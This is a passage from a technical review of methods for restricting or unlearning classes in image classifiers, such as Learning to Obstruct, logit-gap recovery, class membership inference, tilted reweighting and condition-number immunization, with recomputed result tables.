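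In the paper's illustration, R is the device superclass. Accuracy on devices falls from 92% to 66%, a loss of 26 points, while birds fall from 84% to 81% and dogs from 91% to 89%. The average loss for birds and dogs is 2.5 points, so the ratio is 26 ÷ 2.5 = 10.4. This example favors the method, because devices were the superclass used for tuning and birds and dogs look nothing like them. Even so, the learner classifies two thirds of the devices correctly.

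A ratio can make a small effect look large. If accuracy on U falls by two points, a ratio of 2.4 means that accuracy on R falls by only 4.8 points, which would take a learner from 80% to about 75%. With the same loss on U, a 40-point loss on R would require a ratio of 20.

The ratio is also unstable when the loss on U is small. If R loses 3 points and U loses 0.3, the ratio is 10. If random variation lowers the loss on U to 0.1, the ratio rises to 30 with no change in R. In the paper's appendix, the ratio for CIFAR-100's reptiles, with 20 images per class available to the owner, was 56.80. R can lose at most 100 points, so the loss on U must have been small, under two points.

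### Results with ProtoNet and MetaOptNet

Zheng and colleagues compared Learning to Obstruct with two simpler versions. One raises the loss on R without protecting U. The other minimises L_U − L_R directly on the published weights, without simulating a learner. The table gives the average drop ratio over nine ImageNet superclasses.

| Learner and images per class | Only raising the loss on R | No simulated learner | Learning to Obstruct |
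|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, 1 | 1.10 | 3.77 | 4.42 |
| ProtoNet, 5 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MetaOptNet, 1 | 1.95 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| MetaOptNet, 5 | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |

Raising the loss on R alone damages ProtoNet's accuracy on U almost as much as its accuracy on R. Most of the improvement comes from protecting U, and simulating the learner adds surprisingly little. With one image per class, the version without simulation did better on four of the nine superclasses for ProtoNet and on three for MetaOptNet. The small benefit from simulation makes sense if the test involves no training on R, as the data splits imply, because there would be no such training to simulate.

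For a two-point loss on U, ProtoNet's averages correspond to losses on R of about 9 points with one image per class and 5 points with five. In the five-image test, two superclasses had a ratio below 1, meaning U lost more than R. The ratio was 0.69 for coverings, which range from sandals to tiled roofs, and 0.05 for structures, where a two-point loss on U corresponds to a loss on R of about a tenth of a point.

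The MetaOptNet ratios are higher but harder to convert into points. Accuracy on U never fell by two points within the 200 rounds, so Zheng and colleagues took the ratio at the last round, where the denominator, the drop in accuracy on U, was less than two points.

The pattern was similar on SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. ProtoNet averaged 2.60 with one image per class and 1.61 with five, while MetaOptNet averaged 6.74 and 18.01.

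### Results with CLIP

The CLIP experiments used three learning methods. Plain fine-tuning adjusts CLIP's own weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. CoOp learns a better prompt to put around each class name, and Tip-Adapter adds a small module based on the example images. CoOp and Tip-Adapter normally leave CLIP's weights unchanged, so they could hardly have repaired a damaged backbone and would have been easy to obstruct. Zheng and colleagues made the test fairer by letting both methods update CLIP's weights as well.

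The table again gives average drop ratios over nine superclasses.

| Dataset and learner | Only raising the loss on R | No simulated learner | Learning to Obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning | 1.48 | 6.57 | 11.99 |
| CIFAR-100, CoOp | 1.80 | 6.15 | 6.73 |
| CIFAR-100, Tip-Adapter | 2.08 | 4.43 | 10.16 |
| ImageNet, plain fine-tuning | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |
| ImageNet, CoOp | 1.19 | 2.73 | 4.58 |
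| ImageNet, Tip-Adapter | 2.16 | 2.75 | 5.86 |

On ImageNet, the simulated learner more than triples the ratio with plain fine-tuning. If U lost close to two points, R lost about 15 points with plain fine-tuning, 12 with Tip-Adapter and 9 with CoOp.

The appendix extends the CIFAR-100 tests to 19 superclasses. The averages for plain fine-tuning (10.76) and Tip-Adapter (9.80) barely change, but CoOp's falls to 4.80, hardly better than the 4.54 it gets without a simulated learner. CoOp's ratio was below 1 for two superclasses, reptiles (0.56) and a group of vehicles that includes bicycles and trains (0.85).

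Zheng and colleagues also tested whether ordinary unlearning would obstruct a learner. They treated CLIP with selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for R, and then ran the same three learners on CIFAR-100. With five images per class for the owner, dampening's average ratios were 1.09, 1.17 and 1.07, compared with 11.99, 6.73 and 10.16 for Learning to Obstruct.

This comparison is uneven because dampening needs a fair number of images to estimate which weights matter. With 20 images per class, its averages rose to 2.98 for plain fine-tuning, 4.57 for CoOp and 3.55 for Tip-Adapter, while those of Learning to Obstruct rose to 20.04, 16.46 and 10.69. Dampening still did better in some cases. When R was the large omnivores and herbivores, such as camels and elephants, its ratio with CoOp was 23.80, against 4.31 for Learning to Obstruct. The comparison is good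 evidence that dampening obstructs a learner poorly when images are scarce, but it doesn't show how dampening performs with the thousands of images it normally uses.

Poisoning the training data did no better, with a ratio of about 1. An adversary can also easily avoid it by collecting clean images.

### Facial attributes

The experiments on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, are closer to a use someone might want to block. R is a single attribute, such as "bald", and U is the other 11 of 12 chosen attributes. For each attribute, CLIP classifies a photograph by whether it is nearer to a phrase like "a photo of a person with a bald head" or to its opposite. Images are not scarce here, since the owner and the adversary each get a tenth of the training set.

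Zheng and colleagues score these tests by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. In their illustration, AUROC fell from 77% to 63% for "bald" and by at most two points for hats and glasses.

| Restricted attribute | Drop ratio |
|---|---|
| Pale skin | 31.64 |
| Brown hair | 10.01 |
| No beard | 9.48 |
| Bald | 5.20 |
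| Wearing a hat | 4.94 |
| Young | 4.04 |
| Black hair | 2.38 |
| Smiling | 1.96 |
| Blond hair | 1.62 |
| Goatee | 1.11 |
| Grey hair | 0.08 |

The paper prints an average of 8.04, but the 11 values average 6.59. Dividing their sum, 72.46, by nine, the number of superclasses in the other tables, gives the printed figure to within rounding. The averages for the two simpler versions have the same error. They are printed as 3.56 and 3.10 but should be about 2.9 and 2.5. Learning to Obstruct still has a higher average than both, but much of it comes from the pale skin attribute, without which the average would be 4.1.

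It is also unclear whether these ratios were taken at a five-point loss on U, as the table's caption states, or at a two-point loss, as the text states.

Grey hair is the clearest failure, since the other attributes lost about 12 times as much as it did. Zheng and colleagues divided the loss on each unrestricted attribute by the loss on the restricted one to find which attributes decline together. Besides blond and brown hair, the pairs that stood out were grey hair with baldness and the lack of a beard with youth. CLIP may well use some of the same features for both attributes in a pair, and CelebA's photographs probably reinforce this, because grey-haired and bald people are both likely to be older.

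A good drop ratio can hide this damage. Suppose an obstruction lowers accuracy by 10 points on both a restricted hair colour and its neighbour, and leaves the other ten attributes unchanged. The average drop on U is then 10 ÷ 11 = 0.9 points and the ratio is 11, which would be the second-best result in the table. The ImageNet tests could also hide it, because R can be the mammals, including wolves and coyotes, while dogs stay in U.

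### More images, longer training and other learners

An adversary is not limited to five images or the usual number of epochs. Zheng and colleagues varied each separately for the mammal superclass on ImageNet, while the owner's obstruction still used five images per class. The table gives the drop ratios.

| Learner | Standard | Twice the images | Four times the images | Twice the epochs | Four times the epochs |
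|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.93 | 6.34 | 2.82 | 3.06 | 3.64 |
| CoOp | 6.15 | 2.46 | 2.32 | 4.66 | 1.99 |
| Tip-Adapter | 5.92 | 3.09 | 3.76 | 2.68 | 3.16 |

Most of the effect disappears quickly, although the ratios stay above 1 and Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the learners never recover completely. For plain fine-tuning at a two-point loss on U, a ratio of 9.93 means that R lost about 20 points. With four times the images, R loses under 6 points, and that is still only 20 images per class, compared with about 1,300 in ImageNet. The paper does not test more images and longer training together, which is what a determined adversary would try first.

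Mammals were also one of the more successful cases, since only arthropods had a higher ratio on ImageNet with plain fine-tuning, where the average was 7.65. For a typical superclass, the obstruction may stop being useful after a smaller drop.

The owner may also guess wrong about which learner the adversary will use. The next table shows the drop ratio for mammals when the simulation and the test used different learners.

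| Learner simulated by the owner | Tested with plain fine-tuning | Tested with CoOp | Tested with Tip-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.93 | 4.71 | 7.33 |
| CoOp | 4.79 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| Tip-Adapter | 4.16 | 7.75 | 5.92 |

When the learner uses plain fine-tuning, the ratio halves if the owner prepared for a different learner, so Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of simulated learner hardly matters seems too strong for that case. Plain fine-tuning is probably the best choice for an owner who can prepare for only one learner, because it has the highest average across the three tests. However, all three learners update the same CLIP weights, so a learner that trains the network very differently could be a harder test.

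The adversary also needs less time than the defender. Obstructing CLIP on ImageNet against plain fine-tuning took nearly four and a half hours, while the fine-tuning took about 20 minutes. Doubling the number of epochs, which cut the ratio from 9.93 to 3.06, would take the adversary roughly another 20 minutes.

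## Why a fall in accuracy can leave the class in the model, 2024 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues needed hours of simulated training to make a class somewhat harder to learn. Making a model fail on a class is much easier, since it only requires further training on the unrestricted classes (U) without the restricted ones (R). This is the simplest form of class-restricted training, and people do it by accident whenever they adapt a broad classifier with images of only some of its classes. Mai and colleagues studied these accidental cases to find out which part of the network the training damages.

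Classifiers that already covered every class were fine-tuned on about half of the classes, with all weights updated, and then tested on all of them. The fine-tuning images differed in style from the original training images. In the largest test, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs was fine-tuned on sketches of 500 of the 1,000 classes. A companion test used paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 100 of 200 classes. Other tests used 30 of the 65 object classes in Office-Home for fine-tuning, and a group of datasets called VTAB, with CLIP as the starting model.

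The table gives average accuracy in per cent. R stands for the classes missing from the fine-tuning.

| Model | Sketches and renditions, R | Sketches and renditions, U | Office-Home, R | Office-Home, U | VTAB, R | VTAB, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.8 | 23.5 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Fine-tuned on U | 3.5 | 81.3 | 22.4 | 88.3 | 39.1 | 86.4 |
| With a constant from the logit gap | 30.5 | 80.3 | 44.9 | 87.7 | 48.2 | 85.3 |
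| With a constant from trial runs on U | 54.0 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 82.3 | 67.8 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuned on R and U | 69.8 | 72.4 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

From the second row alone, the model appears to have nearly lost R on the sketches and renditions. The next two rows come from the same fine-tuned model with no further training; Mai and colleagues only added one number to the logits of all the missing classes.

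### Where the accuracy went

To check whether the features had degraded, they applied the nearest-prototype test, which ignores the output layer. On the sketches, ordinary accuracy on R fell from 23.4% to 5.3% but prototype accuracy rose from 32.4% to 49.4%, so the backbone had become better at telling the missing classes apart.

They then split the model's probability for a missing class c into two factors:

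p(c) = p(the image belongs to R) × p(c, given that it belongs to R)

The second factor was intact. When the model could choose only among the missing classes, its accuracy on the sketches rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. Only the first factor was damaged, because the logits of U had grown so much larger than those of R that the model gave nearly every image a label from U.

Suppose wolf and fox are in R and dog is in U. These invented logits are for a photograph of a wolf:

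| | Wolf | Fox | Dog | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 3 | 4 | wolf |
| After fine-tuning on U | 2 | 0 | 6 | dog |
| After adding 5 to wolf and fox | 7 | 5 | 6 | wolf |

Fine-tuning lowered the wolf and fox logits by the same amount, so the wolf logit stayed two above the fox logit. The probability of wolf fell to 0.018, but adding the constant to the wolf logit raises it to 0.67. A constant that is too large, however, causes the model to misclassify other images. If a photograph of a dog has logits of 9 for dog and 3 for wolf, a constant above 6 makes the model classify it as a wolf. Such errors lowered accuracy on U to 47.1% in one column of the table.

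The logits of the missing classes fall together because every training image pushes all of them down. Mai and colleagues found that the updates to these classes' rows in the output layer were almost parallel. In a simplified linear network, they also showed that the features of an image from a missing class move with those of the training images most like it. This is why the features improve for the missing classes too. For example, what the backbone learns about sketched dogs also helps with sketched wolves.

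Two methods can find a usable constant without images of R. For each fine-tuning image, the first subtracts the average logit of the missing classes from the average logit of the wrong classes in U, then uses the mean of these differences as the constant. The second divides U into two halves, fine-tunes the original model on one half, and looks for the constant that best balances accuracy on both. On Office-Home, the second method recovered 94% of the accuracy lost on R but lowered accuracy on U by six points. Anyone who receives such a model with its output rows still in place could do the same.

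### How far the finding reaches

The result does not hold for every dataset or every way of training. Prototype accuracy on R fell by 3.6 points on a set of flower photographs and by about one point on SUN397. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam did noticeable harm when the learning rate was too high. Fine-tuning on U also does not reliably lower accuracy on R. On satellite images, accuracy on R dropped from 20.3% to 1.2%, but on Caltech101, a set of 101 kinds of object, it dropped only from 70.4% to 69.1%.

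When the output layer is frozen, the network can lower the logits of R only by changing the features. Prototype accuracy on Office-Home then fell from 73.7% to 69.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised it to 75.8%. Mai and colleagues count this fall as a reason not to freeze the layer. An owner who wants to remove R might see it as a reason to freeze the layer, though a fall of about four points is small.

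The change of style also matters, because it gives the backbone something new to learn that is useful for both R and U. Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025), in *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, did not change the style. They took a small ImageNet network, deleted the output rows of the unwanted classes, and trained it for up to 200 more epochs on the original photographs of the rest. They wanted a better specialist, and accuracy on the kept classes rose from 75.7% to 77.5% on average over five groups of 200 classes. In a two-dimensional plot of features from a specialist in 80 classes, the other 920 classes lost much of their earlier structure.

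This may be the reverse of Mai and colleagues' result, since long training on unchanged images does nothing to preserve features needed only for R. But a plot is weaker evidence than prototype accuracy, and Malashin and Ilyukhin had no reason to measure how well a new output layer could recognise the discarded classes.

Deliberate unlearning tends to follow the pattern Mai and colleagues saw. Gao and colleagues tracked several methods during training and found that accuracy on the forgotten class fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while linear-probe accuracy barely changed throughout. The forgotten class's row in the output layer drifted away from the average features of its images, while the rows of the kept classes stayed aligned with theirs.

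### What a model without the class should answer

A classifier has to give some label to a picture of a class it has never seen. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, and it labelled most automobiles as trucks. In plots of its features, the automobiles merged with the trucks.

Zero accuracy on automobiles is weak evidence that a model has lost the class, because a model that recognises them perfectly but avoids the label also scores zero. An even spread of guesses, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Streisand effect, does not match the reference model either.

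Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and his co-authors turned this into a test, the class membership inference attack. For automobiles, it works like this:

1. Take a retrained reference and record its truck logit for test images of all the kept classes. Train a simple yes-or-no classifier to pick out the trucks from that one number.
2. Apply the classifier to images of automobiles and note what share of them pass as trucks.
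3. Do the same for every other kept class, and average over three retrained references. The class with the highest share, here truck, is the nearest neighbour.
4. Repeat the first two steps for truck with the unlearned model's own logits, and compare its share with the reference's.

The next table gives the shares in per cent for three forgotten classes. A good score is one close to the first row.

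| Model | Automobiles passing as trucks | Beavers passing as shrews | Handwritten 8s passing as 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 90.1 | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Fine-tuned on U | 76.7 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| Kodge and colleagues' removal of directions | 52.2 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Random labels | 35.2 | 11.1 | 46.1 |
| Raising the loss on R | 17.1 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| SalUn | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.6 | 71.4 | 71.3 |

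SalUn, which cut accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to 0.09%, is the furthest from the reference. Training on random labels teaches a model to give automobiles a low logit for every class, so the classifier in step 1 labels hardly any of them as trucks. Among the older methods, plain fine-tuning on U comes closest to the reference. It preserves the similarities between classes, and in Mai and colleagues' experiments it also preserved the features of R. A model can therefore do fairly well on this test and still retain nearly everything it learned about the class.

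The test needs the model's scores and some images of the forgotten class, but not the original training data. In a second version, the outsider trained a single reference model on separate images. The reference model's share was then 83.1%, and SalUn's was 2.1%.

The test detects that somebody removed a class. This matters most for privacy, where the removal itself may be sensitive. It could occasionally matter for misuse, since if a model is unusually unsure only about automobiles, a user can identify pictures of automobiles from that uncertainty.

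### Shifting probability towards similar classes

The last row of the table is the correction that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and his co-authors propose. They first work out what the reference would probably answer, then fine-tune the model to give that answer. The first step removes the restricted class r from the original model's probabilities p and rescales the rest:

p̃(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(r))

Deleting the class's output row gives exactly these probabilities, and so does Baumhauer and colleagues' normalisation. But the reference leans towards similar classes more heavily than p̃ does. The second step therefore tilts the distribution:

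q(y) = p̃(y) e^(βs_y) / Σ_j p̃(j) e^(βs_j)

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to r, and the sum runs over the kept classes. The similarity comes from the angle between the two classes' rows in the output layer, so it needs no extra data. The number β sets the strength of the tilt.

Suppose the original model gives a picture of an automobile probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.01 for frog. Rescaling gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three kept classes. Tilting with similarities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 and β = 10 changes these to 0.75, 0.23 and 0.03. The model then trains for ten epochs, with q as the target for images of R and the ordinary labels for images of U. The formula has a justification in information theory, because q is the closest distribution to the original model's among all distributions over the kept classes with the same average similarity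 to r.

Varying β for the automobile class gave these results:

| β | Accuracy on U (%) | Automobiles passing as trucks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.35 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 94.37 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 94.28 | 82.1 |
| 15 | 93.78 | 87.8 |
| 20 | 77.67 | 98.6 |

The reference's share in this experiment was 90.1%, and the rescaled probabilities alone (β = 0) give a share far from that. The paper treats a higher share as better and chooses β = 10 as the best balance between share and accuracy on U. If the aim is to match the reference, β = 15 comes closer but lowers accuracy on U by half a point, and β = 20 overshoots.

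Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, tilted reweighting had a share of 95.8%, against 95.3% for the reference, and an accuracy on U of 94.3%, against 94.8%. A stronger attack could still distinguish the method's outputs from a retrained model's 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For SalUn, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

Removing many classes is harder. When the method removed ten CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the average share passing as the nearest neighbour fell from 96.3% to 87.1%, and accuracy on U fell from 77.1% to 72.6%. When it removed ten at once, accuracy on U was 74.8%.

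The training target does not include the features. A plot shows automobiles merging with trucks after the correction, as they do in the reference, which is encouraging. However, a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers did almost as well on CIFAR-10, so a model evidently needs little change to give the intended wrong answers. A linear probe would be the natural next test. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), presents the same work under the names MIA-NN for the attack and TRW for the correction.

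### Redistributing the output without touching the model

Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, leave the model unchanged and add a filter after it. They address cases where a classifier has to stop using a label for administrative reasons, such as when an online shop retires a product category or a statistics office merges two industry codes.

The filter needs some images of the retired class and the model's probabilities for them. It needs no images of U, no access to the weights and no training. It has two steps:

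1. Projection. Average the model's outputs over images of the retired class. From every later output, subtract the part that points in the direction of this average. The retired class's own entry shrinks to a small remainder, ε.
2. Redistribution. Rescale the kept classes so that they share 1 − ε, and divide ε among them in fixed proportions m, which come from the same images.

Apart from a final rescaling to make the sum 1, the new probability of a kept class y is

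(1 − ε) p̃(y) + ε m(y)

where p̃ is the same rescaled distribution as before. If ε is 0.02, no class can gain or lose more than about two percentage points compared with p̃. When the remainder is small, then, the filter does nearly the same thing as deleting the output row.

The accuracy figures are consistent with that. Accuracy on R was 0% in every test. With one CIFAR-10 class removed from ResNet18, accuracy on U was 93.52%, slightly above the retrained model's 93.14%. With 60 of CIFAR-100's classes removed, it was 91.83%, against 88.55% for retraining. Peng and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the model learned from the removed classes, which still helps it classify the others. This benefits the shop, but it is also direct evidence that the model retains knowledge from the removed classes.

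With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the KL divergence between the filtered probabilities and the retrained model's was 0.18 on images of U and 1.08 on images of R. Impair and repair did worse on both, at 0.57 and 1.66. With seven classes removed, impair and repair did better than the filter on images of R, at 0.81 compared with 2.19.

Setting up the filter for one CIFAR-10 class took 0.008 seconds, compared with 319 seconds for retraining. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so every probe of the backbone would give the same result as before, and Peng and colleagues note that removing the filter restores the original model. The filter suits an owner who runs the model on a private server and shows only the final probabilities, but it would restrict nothing in a model with public weights.

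### Testing the features

Yong and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs on every image and still have different features. In their experiments, SCRUB, a method that trains a model to copy its original version only on the data to be kept, cut accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class from 98.65% to 0% and kept 98.98% on U. Its features for the forgotten class had a similarity of 0.517 to those of retrained models, lower than the original model's 0.580. Selective synaptic dampening reached 0.603, and POUR-P, a method designed to change the features, reached 0.627. A fresh retrained model scored 0.800.

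After the edit in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), a linear probe recognised the removed class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found a far higher rate, 77%, for a model retrained without the class, so the edit made the class less recognisable than if the model had never seen it. This would be an advantage for preventing misuse. The paper calls the destruction irreversible, but a linear probe cannot establish that. For three other methods tested in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, a small neural network trained on the features recovered more of the forgotten classes than another kind of probe did.

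### What a good report contains

Five results together would let a reader judge whether a model has lost a class:

- Accuracy on R, beside the level expected from guessing. Zero is the wrong target when R is only part of a class.
- Accuracy on U, in percentage points and beside the figure for simply deleting the output rows, which costs nothing. A summary such as the drop ratio cannot replace the two accuracies.
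- Accuracy on the kept classes most like R. The nearest-neighbour test offers a way to choose them, because it finds the class that absorbs most of the restricted images. Some methods also do their worst damage to images of U that lie near the boundary with R.
- At least one test of the features, such as a linear probe or the nearest-prototype test. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* adds a layer-by-layer comparison with the original model, which locates the change in the network.
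- The same measurements for a retrained reference. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also warns against reading a probe's score alone. Yong and colleagues treat the comparison with their ten references as one-sided. A model outside the references' range has not forgotten the class in the way retraining would, but one inside it may still hold traces that the measure missed.

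## Slowing later learning through the shape of the loss, 2025 to 2026

A linear probe can do badly on the restricted classes (R) because the features no longer distinguish them, or because the probe needs much more training than it got. Zheng, Bai and their co-authors tried to make training slow on R while keeping it fast on the unrestricted classes (U), and they asked when this is possible. Learning to Obstruct searches for a backbone with this property by simulating an adversary's training thousands of times. The 2025 method instead uses the condition number, a single number describing the shape of the loss.

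### Why a narrow valley slows gradient descent

The theory assumes a simple adversary, who trains a linear probe by gradient descent. It also assumes a squared loss (the squared difference between the model's scores and the correct ones) and a linear backbone, which is just a table of numbers θ that multiplies the image. The loss is then a smooth bowl. Leaving out a constant factor, its Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, is

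H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

X holds the adversary's images, one per row, so K measures how strongly the images vary in each direction. The singular values of H are the curvatures along the bowl's main directions, and the condition number κ is the largest divided by the smallest. κ is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

In a narrow valley, the steps have to be short enough not to overshoot the steep walls, so they make little progress along the gently sloping floor. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, a step of the right size for the walls removes all the error across the valley but only 1% of the error along it. The standard result for gradient descent with a fixed learning rate is

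‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w* is the best set of output weights, w₀ the starting weights and w_t the weights after t steps. Cutting the right-hand side 100-fold takes about 44 steps at κ = 10, 460 at κ = 100 and 4,600 at κ = 1,000. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ.

The Hessian depends on the images but not on their labels, so an owner needs only unlabelled images of R. For the same reason, the method can't block one use of a set of photographs and allow another. For example, κ would be identical for estimating people's age and for guessing their sexual orientation from the same photographs of faces.

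### What counts as an immunized model

Zheng and colleagues call a linear backbone immunized if it meets three conditions:

- κ on R is much larger than it would be if the adversary trained directly on the raw images.
- κ on U is no larger than it would be on the raw images.
- The lowest loss that an output layer can reach on U is about the same as before.

In their analysis, U is only the task the model originally learned, so the definition does not protect the other harmless tasks people download a backbone for. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, gave up that kind of selectivity and made training slow and unstable on every task.

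To score a backbone, Zheng and colleagues use the relative immunization ratio:

(κ on R after ÷ κ on R before) ÷ (κ on U after ÷ κ on U before)

They count a ratio well above 1 as a success.

### An example with two features

In this example, images have only two features. For U, the matrix K has entries of 4 for the first feature and 1 for the second, with zeros elsewhere. For R, the entries are 1 and 4. Both tasks start with κ = 4.

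If the backbone now doubles the second feature, the second entry of H is multiplied by four, because θ appears twice in the formula for H. The entries for U become 4 and 4, so κ falls to 1. The entries for R become 1 and 16, so κ rises to 16. By the bound above, cutting the squared error 100-fold now takes about 71 steps on R instead of 16, and one step on U. The ratio is (16 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 4) = 16.

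The table adds some less convenient cases.

| Entries for U | Entries for R | Features multiplied by | κ on U | κ on R | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 16 | 16 |
| 2 and 1 | 100 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 → 8 | 100 → 400 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 100 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 → 2 | 100 → 25 | 0.25 |
| 100 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 100 → 1 | 2 → 50 | 2,500 |
| 100 and 1 | 40 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 100 → 1 | 40 → 2.5 | 6.25 |

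When U has entries of 2 and 1 and R has entries of 100 and 1, the first feature dominates both tasks. Stretching it makes both harder by the same factor, and shrinking it makes R easier. No pair of multipliers gives a ratio above 1. Nor does any other invertible linear map (one that a second map can undo), because all of them obey

κ on R ≤ c × κ on U

where c is the value κ would take on R if the map made the bowl for U perfectly round. Here c is 50, and κ on R is already 50 times κ on U before the owner does anything.

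If the entries for R are an exact multiple of those for U, κ is the same for both tasks under every map, and the ratio is always 1. This is a mathematical version of a problem for every removal method. A class and its near neighbour vary in much the same ways, so the owner can stretch little in one without also stretching it in the other.

The fourth row of the table is an exception to Zheng and colleagues' rule that no backbone can separate two tasks whose main directions are the same and in the same order. The first feature dominates both tasks in that row, but U is so much more uneven than R that a backbone that evens out U makes R uneven in the opposite direction. Their argument relies on a formula for the singular values of H that is exact only if the backbone stretches the images along the data's main directions. Comparing how strongly R and U vary in each direction is more accurate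 than comparing the directions alone.

The ratio can indicate success even when R has become much easier to learn. In the last row it is 6.25, although κ on R has fallen from 40 to 2.5. The inequality above also implies that making the bowl for U perfectly round always gives the highest possible ratio, and finding the map that does this requires no knowledge of R. Readers therefore need to see the change in κ on R separately.

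### Two regularisers and the training procedure

The owner could adjust the backbone to change κ directly, but κ depends on only two singular values and can change abruptly. Zheng and colleagues instead add two smoother quantities, or regularisers, to the training loss:

R_well = ½ (largest σ² − average σ²)

R_ill = 1 ÷ [½ (average σ² − smallest σ²)]

Here σ stands for the singular values of H. R_well comes from earlier work on numerical stability. It is zero when all the singular values are equal, so lowering it makes the bowl rounder. R_ill gets smaller as the smallest singular value falls further below the average. For singular values of 4 and 1 it is 0.27, and for 16 and 1 it is 0.016.

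Neither regulariser can replace measuring κ. For example, multiplying every singular value by ten cuts R_ill to a hundredth of its value but leaves κ unchanged. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient descent step on R_well lowers κ, and one on R_ill raises it. The proofs require a unique largest singular value for R_well and a unique smallest one for R_ill.

Training minimises R_ill on R, R_well on U and the ordinary loss on U together, with weights to balance them. Each round has three steps:

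1. Adjust the output layer to lower the loss on U.
2. Compute H for both tasks from the current backbone.
3. Adjust the backbone, using the gradient of the loss on U and the gradients of the two regularisers. Before this, multiply the gradient of R_well by the inverse of K for U, and the gradient of R_ill by the inverse of K for R.

The proofs depend on the inverses cancelling a factor of K in the gradients, and they cover each regulariser on its own. In the full procedure, a step that improves one regulariser may worsen the other, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the owner has to find a good balance of weights by trial and error.

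Real backbones are not linear, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. For these networks, Zheng and colleagues computed H from the network's features and compared κ with its value before immunization, not its value on raw images. They changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet-18 and the final block of a vision transformer (ViT).

### Results

The first test used a linear backbone and house-price data instead of images. The owner protected the model's ability to learn lot sizes (U) and obstructed learning of sale prices (R). κ rose 19-fold on R and fell to about a twentieth on U, so the two changes differed by a factor of 356. Gradient descent became slower on R and faster on U, as the theory predicts. Zheng and colleagues chose the best step size at every step because an arbitrary learning rate would have hidden the effect of κ.

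They then made ten two-way tasks from the MNIST digits and tried all 90 ordered pairs, with one task as R and the other as U. The next table includes IMMA, an earlier immunization method that simulates the adversary's training and was designed for image generators.

| Method | κ on R multiplied by | κ on U multiplied by | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill only | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
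| Changing κ directly | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Both regularisers | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 |

Using R_ill alone slowed training on R the most, but it slowed training on U nearly as much. Raising the loss on R alone had the same problem in the Learning to Obstruct experiments with ProtoNet. Changing κ directly matched the full method on average but failed on 32 of the 90 pairs, whereas the full method succeeded on all of them.

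The ratio of 70 is an average over the pairs. Dividing the two average changes in κ instead gives about 43. κ became 6.3 times larger on R and 6.7 times smaller on U, so the two contribute almost equally. About half of the reported immunization on MNIST therefore comes from making the permitted task easier.

For the deep networks, U was ImageNet. R was either Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, or Country211, which labels each image with one of 211 countries.

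| Network and R | κ on R multiplied by | κ on U multiplied by | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Stanford Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24 → 62.36 |
| ResNet-18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24 → 65.01 |
| ViT, Stanford Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78 → 82.79 |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78 → 83.17 |

The weakest result is for ResNet-18 and Stanford Cars. If the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, an adversary needs about 2.4 times as many, perhaps 24 epochs instead of 10. That hardly matters for a linear probe, which trains only one small layer, and the model lost nearly six points of ImageNet accuracy. The ViT's eightfold rise hinders the adversary more, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by a point. The immunization probably did not cause that improvement, because accuracy also rose under all three other methods when Stanford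 Cars was R. Some of ResNet-18's loss may likewise come from the additional training, since the other methods left it with just under 64%.

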